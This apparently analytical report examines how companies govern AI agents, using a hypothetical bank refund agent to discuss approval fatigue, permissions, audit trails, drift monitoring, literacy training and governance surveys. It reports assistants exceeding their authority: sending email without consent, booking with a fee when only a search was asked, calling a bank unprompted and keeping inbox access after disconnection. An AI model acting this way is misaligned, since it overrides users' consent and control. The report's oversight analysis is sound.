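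The approval step's weakness is volume. At three minutes per refund, approving all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working full-time. Sending only 5% of requests to a supervisor would reduce that to 50 hours. When requests pile up, the easiest remedy is to approve them faster. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers' attention fades over time and that agents may act faster than anyone can review. Reviewers also tend to trust a system that has usually been right, which is known as automation bias.

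IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the supervisor has stopped reading. To find out which, the bank can test reviewers on cases with known answers, as the World Economic Forum suggests. If the bank slips 20 deliberately wrong refunds into the queue and the supervisor approves 12, the approval step offers much less protection than the policy implies.

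Companies can save their reviewers' attention for the actions that need it. Dayos, which sells software for building agents, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the action. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent is barred from handling the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The description and figures come from Dayos's own account, which IMDA published without error rates.

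The method is sensible, but its classification of access requests is doubtful. Dayos puts them in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. A company can withdraw access it gave to the wrong person, but it can't retrieve files that person has already copied.

### Permission to look and permission to act

The two incidents with the assistant Instinct show what happens when permission is too broad. Instinct sent a harmless email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without her agreement. Jason Yeh had asked only for a search but was left with the $200 cancellation fee.

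In both cases the assistant moved from looking to acting. Vogel wrote in October that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send emails from it. A specific permission sets out the action, what it applies to, any limit, and when it ends. For example, Stanton's assistant could have had permission to read her messages and draft replies until the end of the month, but not to send anything. Yeh's could have had permission to search for tables, or to book one only if cancelling was free.

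Users can set such limits only if the developer has built them. Yeh could hardly have separated searching from booking if Instinct had offered a single switch for both. Vogel's July warning was about deployers, but much of this remedy therefore depends on developers.

Narrow permissions also lead to more approval requests, and a user who sees 40 a day may start to approve them all. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, deals with this by varying how long an approval lasts. According to IMDA, it reads files without asking, and permission to edit them expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a command can last for a whole project, but a suspicious variation of that command triggers a new request. This is a reasonable compromise, but people are likely to forget the permissions that never expire.

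Revoking a permission can be difficult too. One person who tested Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account, and another couldn't get his data deleted. Instinct might still have had access to the inbox, or it might have been using messages it had already copied. The user can't tell which, so Vogel wants independent testers to confirm that assistants fully disconnect.

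Consent doesn't protect users from attackers either. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle revealed a flaw in the Mac app for Meta's assistant Muse that could let malicious software already on a computer take over the assistant. Meta quickly fixed the flaw. An attacker who takes over an assistant gets whatever access its user has granted, so narrow permissions limit the damage.

In late October, large financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts, and that one had called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents. The head of the brokerage Schwab said his company was blocking unauthorised ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that the incidents were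 "in no way cyberattacks".

Vogel thinks each side has a point, and she is probably right, because Sacks is talking about whether the customer agreed and Dimon about whether the bank did. Someone who gives an assistant a banking password has agreed to something, so it would be wrong to treat the assistant as a thief. But when the bank receives a correct password, it may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with the customer, the customer's assistant or a criminal. If money then goes to the wrong account, the customer, the bank and the assistant's provider will disagree about who authorised the payment.

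Both arguments have gaps. A user's consent to share data doesn't cover an agent that does more than the user asked, and the agent that filed the complaint may have done so. Security may not be the banks' only motive, because they also have a commercial reason to keep other companies' assistants away from their customers.

Part of the solution is technical. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to someone accountable for it, and permissions no broader than those of the person it acts for. A bank customer could then let an assistant see a balance but not make payments, and the bank could cut off the assistant without locking out the customer. But IMDA concedes that most login systems assume a single individual and cope badly with agents that act for several people. The World Economic Forum has no general method for settling conflicts between agents that represent different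 organisations and follow different approval rules.

### The simulated crisis

EqualAI's roadmap for agents grew out of a simulated crisis it ran for senior executives. Besides vague vendor contracts, the exercise exposed two gaps at the mock company. According to Vogel, the audit trails were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done, and people assumed someone was overseeing the agents although nobody had been assigned the job. The gaps were worst where speed had taken priority over precaution.

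An audit trail might record only that the bank's agent issued a $180 refund at 14:02. If the money went to the wrong card, the bank couldn't tell whether the customer gave the wrong number, the agent misread it or the customer database was out of date. The World Economic Forum wants companies to be able to reconstruct which information and tools an agent used, which checkpoint applied, who approved the action and what happened next. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. IMDA also recommends making records of failures impossible to delete.

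Vogel's article doesn't describe the crisis or give the number of executives who took part. RAND, a research organisation, has published more about similar exercises for governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns, facing a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. Details like these help readers judge how much of a finding came from the participants rather than the script.

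EqualAI's exercise used a mock company, so it can illustrate weaknesses but can't measure how common they are. Vogel describes the company as lacking sufficient AI governance. If the exercise's designers gave it poor logs and vague contracts, the executives were bound to find them. The unassigned oversight could be more revealing, since the executives may have made the same assumption during the exercise that they make at work. But Vogel doesn't say whether the executives or the scenario left oversight unassigned.

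Other evidence on how common these gaps are is mixed. Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, thinks organisations that use agents probably have at least some controls, such as human approval before high-impact actions or logs for auditors. That is one security specialist's opinion, and an organisation can keep some logs and still have a thin audit trail. In Arctera's survey, only 19% of companies could prove that their policies worked.

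A company will learn more by running an exercise on itself. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) explains how to do this with fictional scenarios, discussion prompts and a template for recording what needs to change. The bank's executives could also ask for the full record of one real refund from the previous Tuesday. If nobody can produce it, they have found a real gap in the bank's record-keeping.

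### Testing for model drift

An agent that worked well in January can make more mistakes by June. This is called model drift, and it can happen even if nobody at the bank has changed the agent. The vendor may have updated the model, customers may have started asking about a new card, or the bank may have changed its refund policy without updating the documents the agent reads.

The bank first needs a baseline from before release. A good test covers the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. When Google and the Singapore government tested agents that help people apply for social assistance, the agents often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the logs of their reasoning showed that they sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed they had to include everything they were given. Developers can use those reasons to write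 better instructions, which they couldn't do from a test score alone.

Suppose the tests show that the bank's refund agent makes an error in 2% of cases. After release, staff check a random 400 cases each week, in which they should find about eight errors. The number will vary by chance, so the bank raises an alarm only at 14 or more. If p is the true error rate, the chance of an alarm in any week is:

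P(14 or more errors) = 1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 13, of C(400, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 400 cases contain errors. The formula treats the cases as independent and gives these results.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 400 cases | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of at least one alarm in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 8 | 3% | 12% |
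| 3% | 12 | 32% | 78% |
| 4% | 16 | 73% | over 99% |
| 5% | 20 | 94% | over 99% |

The bank will therefore get a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year, and will catch a rise to 5% in the first week about 94% of the time. If it lowered the threshold to 12 errors, it would catch that rise 98% of the time but get false alarms in 11% of weeks, or about one every two months, and the staff who investigate them might begin to ignore the alarms.

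The test is much worse at catching slow drift. A rise from 2% to 3% means 50% more errors, or 200 more each week across all 20,000 cases, but the test will probably miss it in any one week. The bank can also total the results of four weeks of checks. An alarm at 43 errors in 1,600 cases would catch a 3% error rate about as often as four separate weekly checks, with less than a third as many false alarms. It would react more slowly to a sudden jump, so the bank should keep the weekly alarm as well.

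Random sampling also tends to miss rare errors. Suppose the agent sends a customer's bank statement to a stranger in one case out of 10,000. This would happen about twice a week, and a typical week's sample would have only a 4% chance of including either case. Even if it did, the checker would record one error, far short of 14. For errors this serious, the bank needs software that checks every outgoing statement, and a rule that a single failure raises the alarm.

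The overall error rate can also obscure a problem that affects a small group of customers. If 1% of customers write in Spanish and the agent's error rate for them jumps from 2% to 50%, the overall rate rises only to about 2.5%. The alarm would go off in about 13% of weeks, even though half of those customers were getting wrong answers. The bank could check extra cases from small groups and count them separately.

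All these figures assume that the checkers spot every error. If they tire and miss 30% of errors, a true error rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the chance of an alarm in the first week drops from 94% to about 54%. Checkers may also miss errors that leave no trace in the record, such as a refusal that looks reasonable because the customer never mentioned an important fact.

A second kind of test helps find the cause of drift. The World Economic Forum recommends repeating the pre-release tests at regular intervals. If the agent does worse than before on the 300 old requests, the model, its instructions or its tools have probably changed. If the agent's score holds steady while errors in live cases rise, the customers or the bank's rules have more likely changed, and the old requests may no longer be a good test.

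Vogel told Fox Business that feedback loops can be a plan and a regular schedule for testing. Scheduled tests are necessary but often come too late. If a vendor updates the model on a Thursday and the next test is on Monday, the agent will run all weekend on a model nobody at the bank has tested. IMDA therefore recommends that companies also define events that trigger a review, such as a new model, a changed tool, a new regulation or strange behaviour by the agent.

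### After an alarm

If the checkers find 14 errors one week, somebody should first read the cases, because the alarm could be false. If the cases have nothing in common, chance is a plausible explanation. If nine of them involve refunds on the new card, something has probably changed.

While staff investigate, the bank could keep the agent running but lower its refund limit to $50 or stop it from handling the new card. IMDA advises deciding in advance how strongly to respond to each type of alert. Some can wait for a scheduled review, while others should halt the agent until a person has looked at them.

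Switching the agent off can itself cause harm. Customers will still need refunds and replacement cards, and the staff who used to handle these requests may have left or forgotten how. IMDA warns that companies can lose basic skills as agents take over routine work. A bank that has tested the off switch should also test whether its remaining staff can handle a Saturday's requests.

The bank then has to find everyone the fault affected. The checkers found 14 errors in 400 cases, or 3.5%, which suggests roughly 700 errors among all 20,000 cases that week. If the log records which card and which rule each refund involved, staff can search for the rest in minutes. If the audit trail is as thin as the one in EqualAI's exercise, the bank will have to go through thousands of cases by hand or wait for complaints, and customers who received too much money are unlikely to complain.

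Vogel wants companies to decide before deployment who investigates an assistant's unauthorised actions, who can halt them and how users are compensated. She also wants failures reported and studied, and compares this with aviation, where pilots and airlines report near misses. For the bank, a near miss might be a $5,000 refund that a supervisor rejected. It is easy to forget because no money was lost, but it may reveal a fault that will cost the bank $5,000 next time. An employee who expects blame won't report it, which is a practical reason for the internal trust that Vogel mentioned in July.

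Once the bank has a fix, it should repeat the tests before restoring the agent's full powers. The World Economic Forum adds that a person should review such changes instead of letting the system apply them automatically, and that the company should record each version. Without that record, the next investigator may not know which version of the agent made the mistake.

### How much the guidance agrees

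Vogel's claim that leading organisations have independently agreed on best practice can be tested against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Singapore's framework and the World Economic Forum's playbook.

Vogel is largely right about which controls companies should have. Under all three, companies should decide who is responsible for a system, monitor it in use and be able to shut it down. Singapore's framework and the Forum's playbook, which focus on agents, also recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, enforcing limits in software, keeping records that make its actions traceable, and expanding its use gradually. Vogel recommends similar controls in her interview and article.

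The claim of independence is weaker. The Forum designed its playbook to work within the NIST framework, and the playbook cites Singapore's framework, which cites an earlier Forum report on agents. The country's minister for digital development launched Singapore's framework at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). EqualAI has run its training programme with the Forum. Borrowing good ideas is sensible, but agreement among these four organisations is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same answer separately.

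The agreement also weakens when it comes to human approval. A refund of $30 by the bank's agent shows the difference.

| Guidance | When a person must approve | The $30 refund |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation defines its own human oversight | The bank decides |
| IMDA | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and wherever users ask for it | Probably needs approval, since payments are an example of irreversible actions |
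| World Economic Forum | Every consequential action needs a checkpoint, but it need not be a person | A software rule could approve it |
| Vogel, on personal assistants | Assistants should ask before acting | Not covered, since the agent works for the bank |

NIST published its framework in January 2023, before most companies had heard of AI agents, which helps explain why it doesn't list actions that need approval. IMDA says companies should require human approval for actions such as payments, messages and permanent deletions. The World Economic Forum, by contrast, says checkpoints "need not always be human-in-the-loop" and that fixed software rules can replace people at scale.

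The Forum has a practical reason for this. It counts customer-facing interactions as consequential events, which would cover nearly everything the bank's chatbot does, and no bank could have a person approve every reply. A rule could check whether the charge exists, whether the customer has already had a refund and whether the amount is below $200. It would be quicker than a tired supervisor and perhaps more reliable, but it would catch only the problems its author anticipated.

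IMDA's framework is more flexible than its list suggests. It also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. One case study covers Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent pays salaries. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The director approves the payments only as a group and in advance, so whether this counts as human approval depends on how much the director can foresee.

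The guidance is also still changing. IMDA notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and it published a revised framework four months after the first, based on feedback from more than 60 companies. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was still asking in February for information about the security of agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). In October Vogel wrote that "we have not yet settled on what authorization means" when software acts. She was discussing personal assistants in bank accounts, but the bank's own agent raises a similar problem. If the bank let a software rule approve every refund below $200, it could cite the World Economic Forum in support, while a critic could cite Singapore's list to argue that the bank had removed a necessary human check.

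## Teaching staff and customers about AI

People who check AI output need to be able to recognise its mistakes. Vogel's fifth area, AI literacy, means knowing enough about AI to use it competently and recognise its risks. In July she said AI literacy helps people avoid causing harm and keeps them from creating liability for themselves or their employer. She also linked a lack of it to "increasing distrust of AI" among the public.

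Research partly supports the claim about harm. Practical training can change how people question AI, but trained professionals still do worse when AI gives them bad advice. Nobody seems to have tested whether literacy reduces legal risk. The claim about distrust is the weakest, because people who know more about AI are often less keen to use it.

### What people would learn

EqualAI's playbook for boards recommends training suited to each role, including scenario workshops and expert briefings for directors and senior leaders. It doesn't set out the lessons, but the bank with the refund agent might use lessons like these.

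| Role | What they would learn | A useful exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Director | What the agent can do with customers' money, and which figures the board should see | Question managers about an invented month in which wrong refunds doubled |
| Manager who owns the agent | How its limits, tests and logs work, and which changes call for a new test | Decide whether to restart the agent after an alarm |
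| Front-line employee | Which data may go into AI tools, why a fluent answer can be wrong, and when to overrule it | Find the wrong refunds in a batch without knowing how many there are |

Customers need less teaching than staff. Vogel wants them to understand how a company uses AI, how it will not use AI, and how they benefit. The bank could cover this with three sentences in the chat window: an AI system answers messages here and can refund charges up to $200, the bank doesn't use these conversations to set credit limits, and most refunds take a minute.

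Her list omits how to reach a person and contest a decision, which is what an unhappy customer needs most. The playbook's reporting channels for consumers would partly fill this gap. Customers would also benefit from knowing how often the system is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that technical benchmark scores may mean little to the public and recommends simpler summaries of expected performance. For example, a company could tell customers, "Our agent gets about one refund in 50 wrong."

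EqualAI (2025) launched its own AI Literacy Initiative in January of that year, with a podcast series, an online collection of resources, expert meetings, and workshops that build on its sessions for congressional staff. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for part of it. The announcement says the initiative will help people use AI confidently and support wider adoption, but it doesn't say how EqualAI would check whether participants make fewer mistakes.

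### The EU's literacy duty

Companies in the European Union have a legal duty to teach their staff about AI. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It originally required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, had sufficient AI literacy.

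The Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the Act's high-risk duties, softened the Act's AI literacy duty on 27 July 2026, three days after Fox Business published Vogel's interview. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy instead of ensuring it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the new duty an obligation of effort, and says many businesses had thought it hard to prove they were meeting the old one.

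A bank therefore wouldn't break the rule just because one clerk learned nothing from a course. But a company might now try to satisfy the rule with a slideshow. Article 4 also covers only people who work for the company or on its behalf, so it leaves out the customers mentioned in Vogel's advice. Separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

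### Whether training helps people catch errors

A duty to ensure literacy would have been hard to meet if it required staff to reliably catch AI's mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average accuracy of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points.

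Their 20-hour course had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically, which is roughly what a company would teach. The training didn't remove the problem, but because all 44 physicians had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

Puppart and Aru (2025) compared trained and untrained final-year high school students in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned some of the students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce that share. But it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations,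 according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study.

Practice seems to work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, all 116 solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but some of these prompts lacked important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who hadn't. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final scores were also modestly higher.

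Classes were assigned to the workshop by the school timetable rather than at random, and the researchers left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test, so some of the difference may come from the pupils. The workshop also didn't teach them to check facts against other sources, which is much of a bank supervisor's job. Still, the contrast with Puppart and Aru's text is a reason to spend training time on finding faults in real answers. For images, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training helped professionals tell real pictures from AI-generated ones.

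Training can also make people too suspicious. Earlier courses on spotting AI-generated faces often made people more likely to reject real photographs as fake. In two experiments on classifying images, people tended to perform worse when urged to be sceptical of AI advice, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

The cost of too much suspicion depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose staff review 10,000 of the agent's proposed refunds, of which 200 are wrong. Training raises the share of wrong refunds they catch from 50% to 70%, but they also reject an extra 1% of the correct ones:

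extra errors caught = 200 × 0.20 = 40

extra correct refunds rejected = 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

The training is worthwhile only if a missed error costs the bank at least 2.5 times as much as a needless rejection. That is likely if a second look takes three minutes, and less likely if the customer waits a week for the money. Puppart and Aru's students saw wrong advice half the time, so their results are weak evidence about staff who see an error once in 50 cases and may have stopped checking.

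Knowing more about AI does not always help someone use it well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played as a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but no better on its item about recognising AI persuasion. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved. A bank that judges its course by a quiz or satisfaction survey could easily conclude that the course worked when staff still approve wrong refunds.

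Knowledge of the subject also offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The bank should probably have its refund specialists review the agent's work, even if younger colleagues know more about AI.

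Changing the task may help as much as teaching the person. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran an experiment with 179 students and found that those better at prompting and checking AI gained the most from it. They recommend short courses in these skills, but they measured the skills rather than teaching them, so they can't show that the courses would work. They also gave some novices, chosen at random, a map of the topics to study, which made results less uneven. For the bank's supervisor, the equivalent might be a short checklist on the approval screen.

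### Whether literacy lowers legal risk

Vogel's legal claim is plausible for staff training, because training records could help the bank show that it took reasonable care if a customer sues for negligence. In Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, she went further, saying that strong, well-communicated governance "serves as the best defense" as litigation increases, but she named no case in which it had worked.

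Training wouldn't help much in a case like Moffatt's, because no employee checked the chatbot's answer before the customer received it. Training can also provide evidence against a company, because a supervisor who learned to recognise a fault and then ignored it looks more careless than one who never knew about it. That is a poor reason to leave staff untrained, since a court is unlikely to look favourably on ignorance either.

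A less attractive effect of teaching customers is that it could reduce the bank's liability without making its agent more accurate. Moffatt won partly because a customer had no reason to doubt one page of the airline's website. If the bank tells every customer that its agent makes mistakes and that only a person can confirm a refund, customers who rely on the agent's promise may have a weaker claim. Customers would also have to check the agent's answers themselves.

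### Whether ignorance causes distrust

Vogel told Fox Business that most people don't know they are using AI, don't want to use it and don't know how. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found in seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, which suggests that ignorance isn't what makes people reluctant.

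One of the studies used an Ipsos survey to compare 27 countries. The survey asked, for example, whether people thought AI products made their lives easier and whether they trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. If one country's AI literacy score was twice another's, the average share of people who agreed with four such statements was about 6 percentage points lower, or just under 4 after adjusting for human development. Agreement with the trust statement alone was also lower in countries with higher AI literacy.

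This is the most direct evidence against Vogel's claim, but it has serious weaknesses. The literacy score combines measures such as AI jobs, online courses and programming activity, so it may describe a country's specialists better than its bank customers. Ipsos ran the survey in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. A single survey also can't show whether distrust is increasing, and Fox Business gives no figure for the increase Vogel described.

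The studies of individuals measured people's knowledge directly. Among 234 American students, willingness to use AI for assignments was half a point lower on a five-point scale for every ten additional correct answers on a 25-question test. Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. In their survey of 1,000 people, those with lower literacy were more interested in AI products, even though they feared AI's impact on humanity more and thought it less capable. The survey gives Vogel some support on fear, but it also shows that people can fear AI and still want to use it.

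The effect of knowing more about AI also depends on the task. In another of the studies, with 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to let it do things that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while those who knew more were more willing to let it do tasks such as checking facts. Checking a refund against the bank's records is closer to fact-checking, so Vogel's claim may hold better for this agent than for AI in general.

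Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the study of 401 people's past use of AI. People with higher AI literacy were clearly less likely to have tried image generators, AI health apps and other tools that most people had never used. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and was statistically significant only with some sets of controls, so the study is poor evidence that people who understand AI avoid chatbots.

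All of this research measured literacy without trying to change it, so it can't show what would happen if a bank taught its customers about AI. Customers may also be willing to use AI without trusting it. For example, someone who distrusts a chatbot may still use it to avoid an hour-long telephone queue.

Tully and colleagues nevertheless suggest that companies could promote "an aura of magic" to customers who know little about AI, although they warn against exploiting them. This conflicts with the commercial lesson Vogel draws, because a bank that followed the suggestion would have a reason to explain less to its customers.

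### Systems that deserve trust

Distrust may also be a sensible response to systems that make mistakes. At a 2% error rate, the bank's agent gets 400 refund requests wrong each week. Halving the error rate would prevent 200 of those mistakes, while a course for customers would prevent almost none, though it might help people notice a mistake and complain. How a company responds to complaints also matters. Moffatt would probably have gained more from an employee with the power to correct the mistake than from a lesson on language models.

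On this view, a bank that teaches its customers to trust a faulty agent makes them easier to harm. The bank should fix the agent and offer quick redress before it explains the agent to customers, and any explanation should leave them as wary as the agent's error rate warrants.

Public attitudes don't seem to follow reliability very closely. Many people in Tully and colleagues' studies were drawn to AI because it seemed magical, a reason unrelated to its error rate. Customers also won't know that the bank has halved its errors unless it tells them, and they need to know a little about the system to understand the figure. Better systems and redress should probably come first, but they won't build trust without some explanation.

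Vogel's position is closer to this than her remarks on literacy suggest. She told Fox Business that stronger expectations were needed to build trust and "ensure these systems deserve our trust". In the Partnership on AI interview, she said that consumers respond to transparency, accountability and plans for when things go wrong. Her example was an unnamed company that had prepared well and could quickly answer its board, investors and regulators after an incident at a similar company. She cited no measure of whether its customers trusted it more.

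This position partly conflicts with EqualAI's aim of wider adoption, because some customers who learn how the refund agent works will avoid it. If the bank wants its system to deserve trust, it should count those customers among the course's successes and keep enough staff to answer their calls.

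## Whether corporate AI governance reduces harm, and what it costs

Those staff cost money, as do the bank's logs, its weekly tests and the hours its supervisors spend approving refunds. EqualAI's maxim that good governance is good business implies that the company recovers these costs. Surveys find that companies with more governance report smaller losses and better returns from AI, but none shows that governance is the reason. Most of the surveys come from firms that sell governance products or advice.

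The maxim also leaves out some of the harm. If the bank's agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds a week, each worth $30, and the customers give up, the bank is $3,000 a week better off. A good audit would find those errors, and the bank would have to pay for both the audit and the refunds. Governance can therefore reduce harm without being good business. Nearly all the evidence measures effects on the company rather than on customers.

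### Data breaches

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record. The Ponemon Institute did the research for IBM, which sells security software. It conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, across 16 countries and regions. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million and that 43% of the sample had such an incident, up from 20% a year earlier.

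If that 43% is also the share of breaches in the overall average, the other breaches cost about $4.69 million each:

(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 4.69

Shadow AI would then be associated with an extra $0.7 million per breach. But where a company is based makes a far bigger difference, since the average American breach cost $11.5 million. If breaches elsewhere cost $4.3 million on average, and the share of American companies was ten percentage points higher among the shadow AI cases, that alone would add 0.10 × (11.5 − 4.3) = $0.72 million, the whole gap. The study examines each cost factor in isolation, so it can't rule this out.

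Companies that controlled who or what could log in to each system had breach costs $225,622 lower, or about 4.5% of the average breach cost. The difference is modest, and these controls are ordinary security work that many companies did long before they used AI.

The larger problem is that every organisation in the study had a breach. With no unbreached organisations for comparison, IBM's figures give some evidence about what affects the cost of a breach but almost none about what affects the chance of having one.

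One comparison offers limited evidence that access controls prevent AI-related breaches. Among organisations that had such a breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, so only 8% had them. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data. But the two figures may not use the same definition, and people are likely to decide after a breach that their controls weren't proper.

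IBM also advertises savings of $1.93 million per breach from "extensive use of AI and automation in security". This figure compares companies that use a lot of AI to defend themselves with companies that use none, so it is an argument for using more AI and does not measure how well companies govern it.

### What executives told EY

In the summer of 2025, the consultancy EY asked more directly about governance in a survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue (EY, 2025). Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

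The difference may be smaller than "65% more likely" suggests. Overall, 48% of companies reported cost savings. If half the companies had real-time monitoring, the figures would be about 60% with it and 36% without it. That would still be a big difference, but two in five companies with monitoring would have reported no savings.

EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with clearly defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at those that had lost $1 million or less. Hindsight is a more likely explanation for this difference than company size, because larger companies have more to lose but usually have more controls too. An executive whose company has just lost $10 million has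 probably learned which controls were missing, while one whose company has been luckier may still believe that all of its controls work.

These executives may not have known. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. The share was 11% among chief risk officers and 6% among chief executives.

EY's definition of harm is also very broad and includes setbacks to sustainability goals and breaches of AI rules. In its survey, 99% of companies had lost money to AI-related risks, whereas only 8% in McKinsey's survey of the same year had experienced an AI incident. The average loss in EY's survey was $4.4 million, less than half a percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company surveyed. Infosys, which sells IT services, found an average loss of $800,000 over two years, according to CIO Dive. Because the losses are so uncertain, it is hard to say how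 much governance a company could pay for by avoiding them.

An EY (2026) survey published on 3 December asked 1,754 business and government leaders whether they could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. Only 6% said they could do all three, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

| What respondents reported | With full controls | Others |
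|---|---|---|
| Time or cost savings on tasks were a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |
| They had stopped every wrong agent action before it took effect (among those that had seen one) | 77% | 62% |
| They would let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| They would let agents handle regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |

The second row is the best evidence in these surveys that controls reduce harm, because it concerns mistakes that a company stopped. The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the smaller group had about 100 respondents. But EY didn't ask how serious the mistakes were, and a company with few agents doing simple work would find it easier both to control them all and to stop every error.

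The last two rows suggest that companies with better controls also trust their agents with more. If new controls cut the bank's rate of wrong refunds by 40%, and the bank then gave its agent 65% more refunds to handle, the number of wrong refunds would hardly change (0.60 × 1.65 = 0.99). More customers would benefit from quick refunds, and the bank would be right to call the controls good business, but they would hardly have reduced the total harm.

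### Errors in both directions

Well-run companies probably have more governance and fewer losses for the same reasons, such as competent managers and enough money. This makes governance look more effective than it is. KPMG, another firm that sells advice, also linked governance with stronger performance in a survey of more than 1,750 leaders in February 2026, and the same doubt applies.

Monitoring has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI agents at each of two banks would together make 100 serious errors a year without added controls. The first bank has little governance and notices 20 of its errors. The second introduces controls that halve its errors to 50, and its better monitoring finds 40 of them. In a survey, the second bank would report twice as many errors as the first, although its agents made half as many.

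Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so the surveys can't provide a reliable upper or lower limit for the effect of governance. Surveying more executives wouldn't help, because their answers would contain the same errors.

### A trial that could show cause

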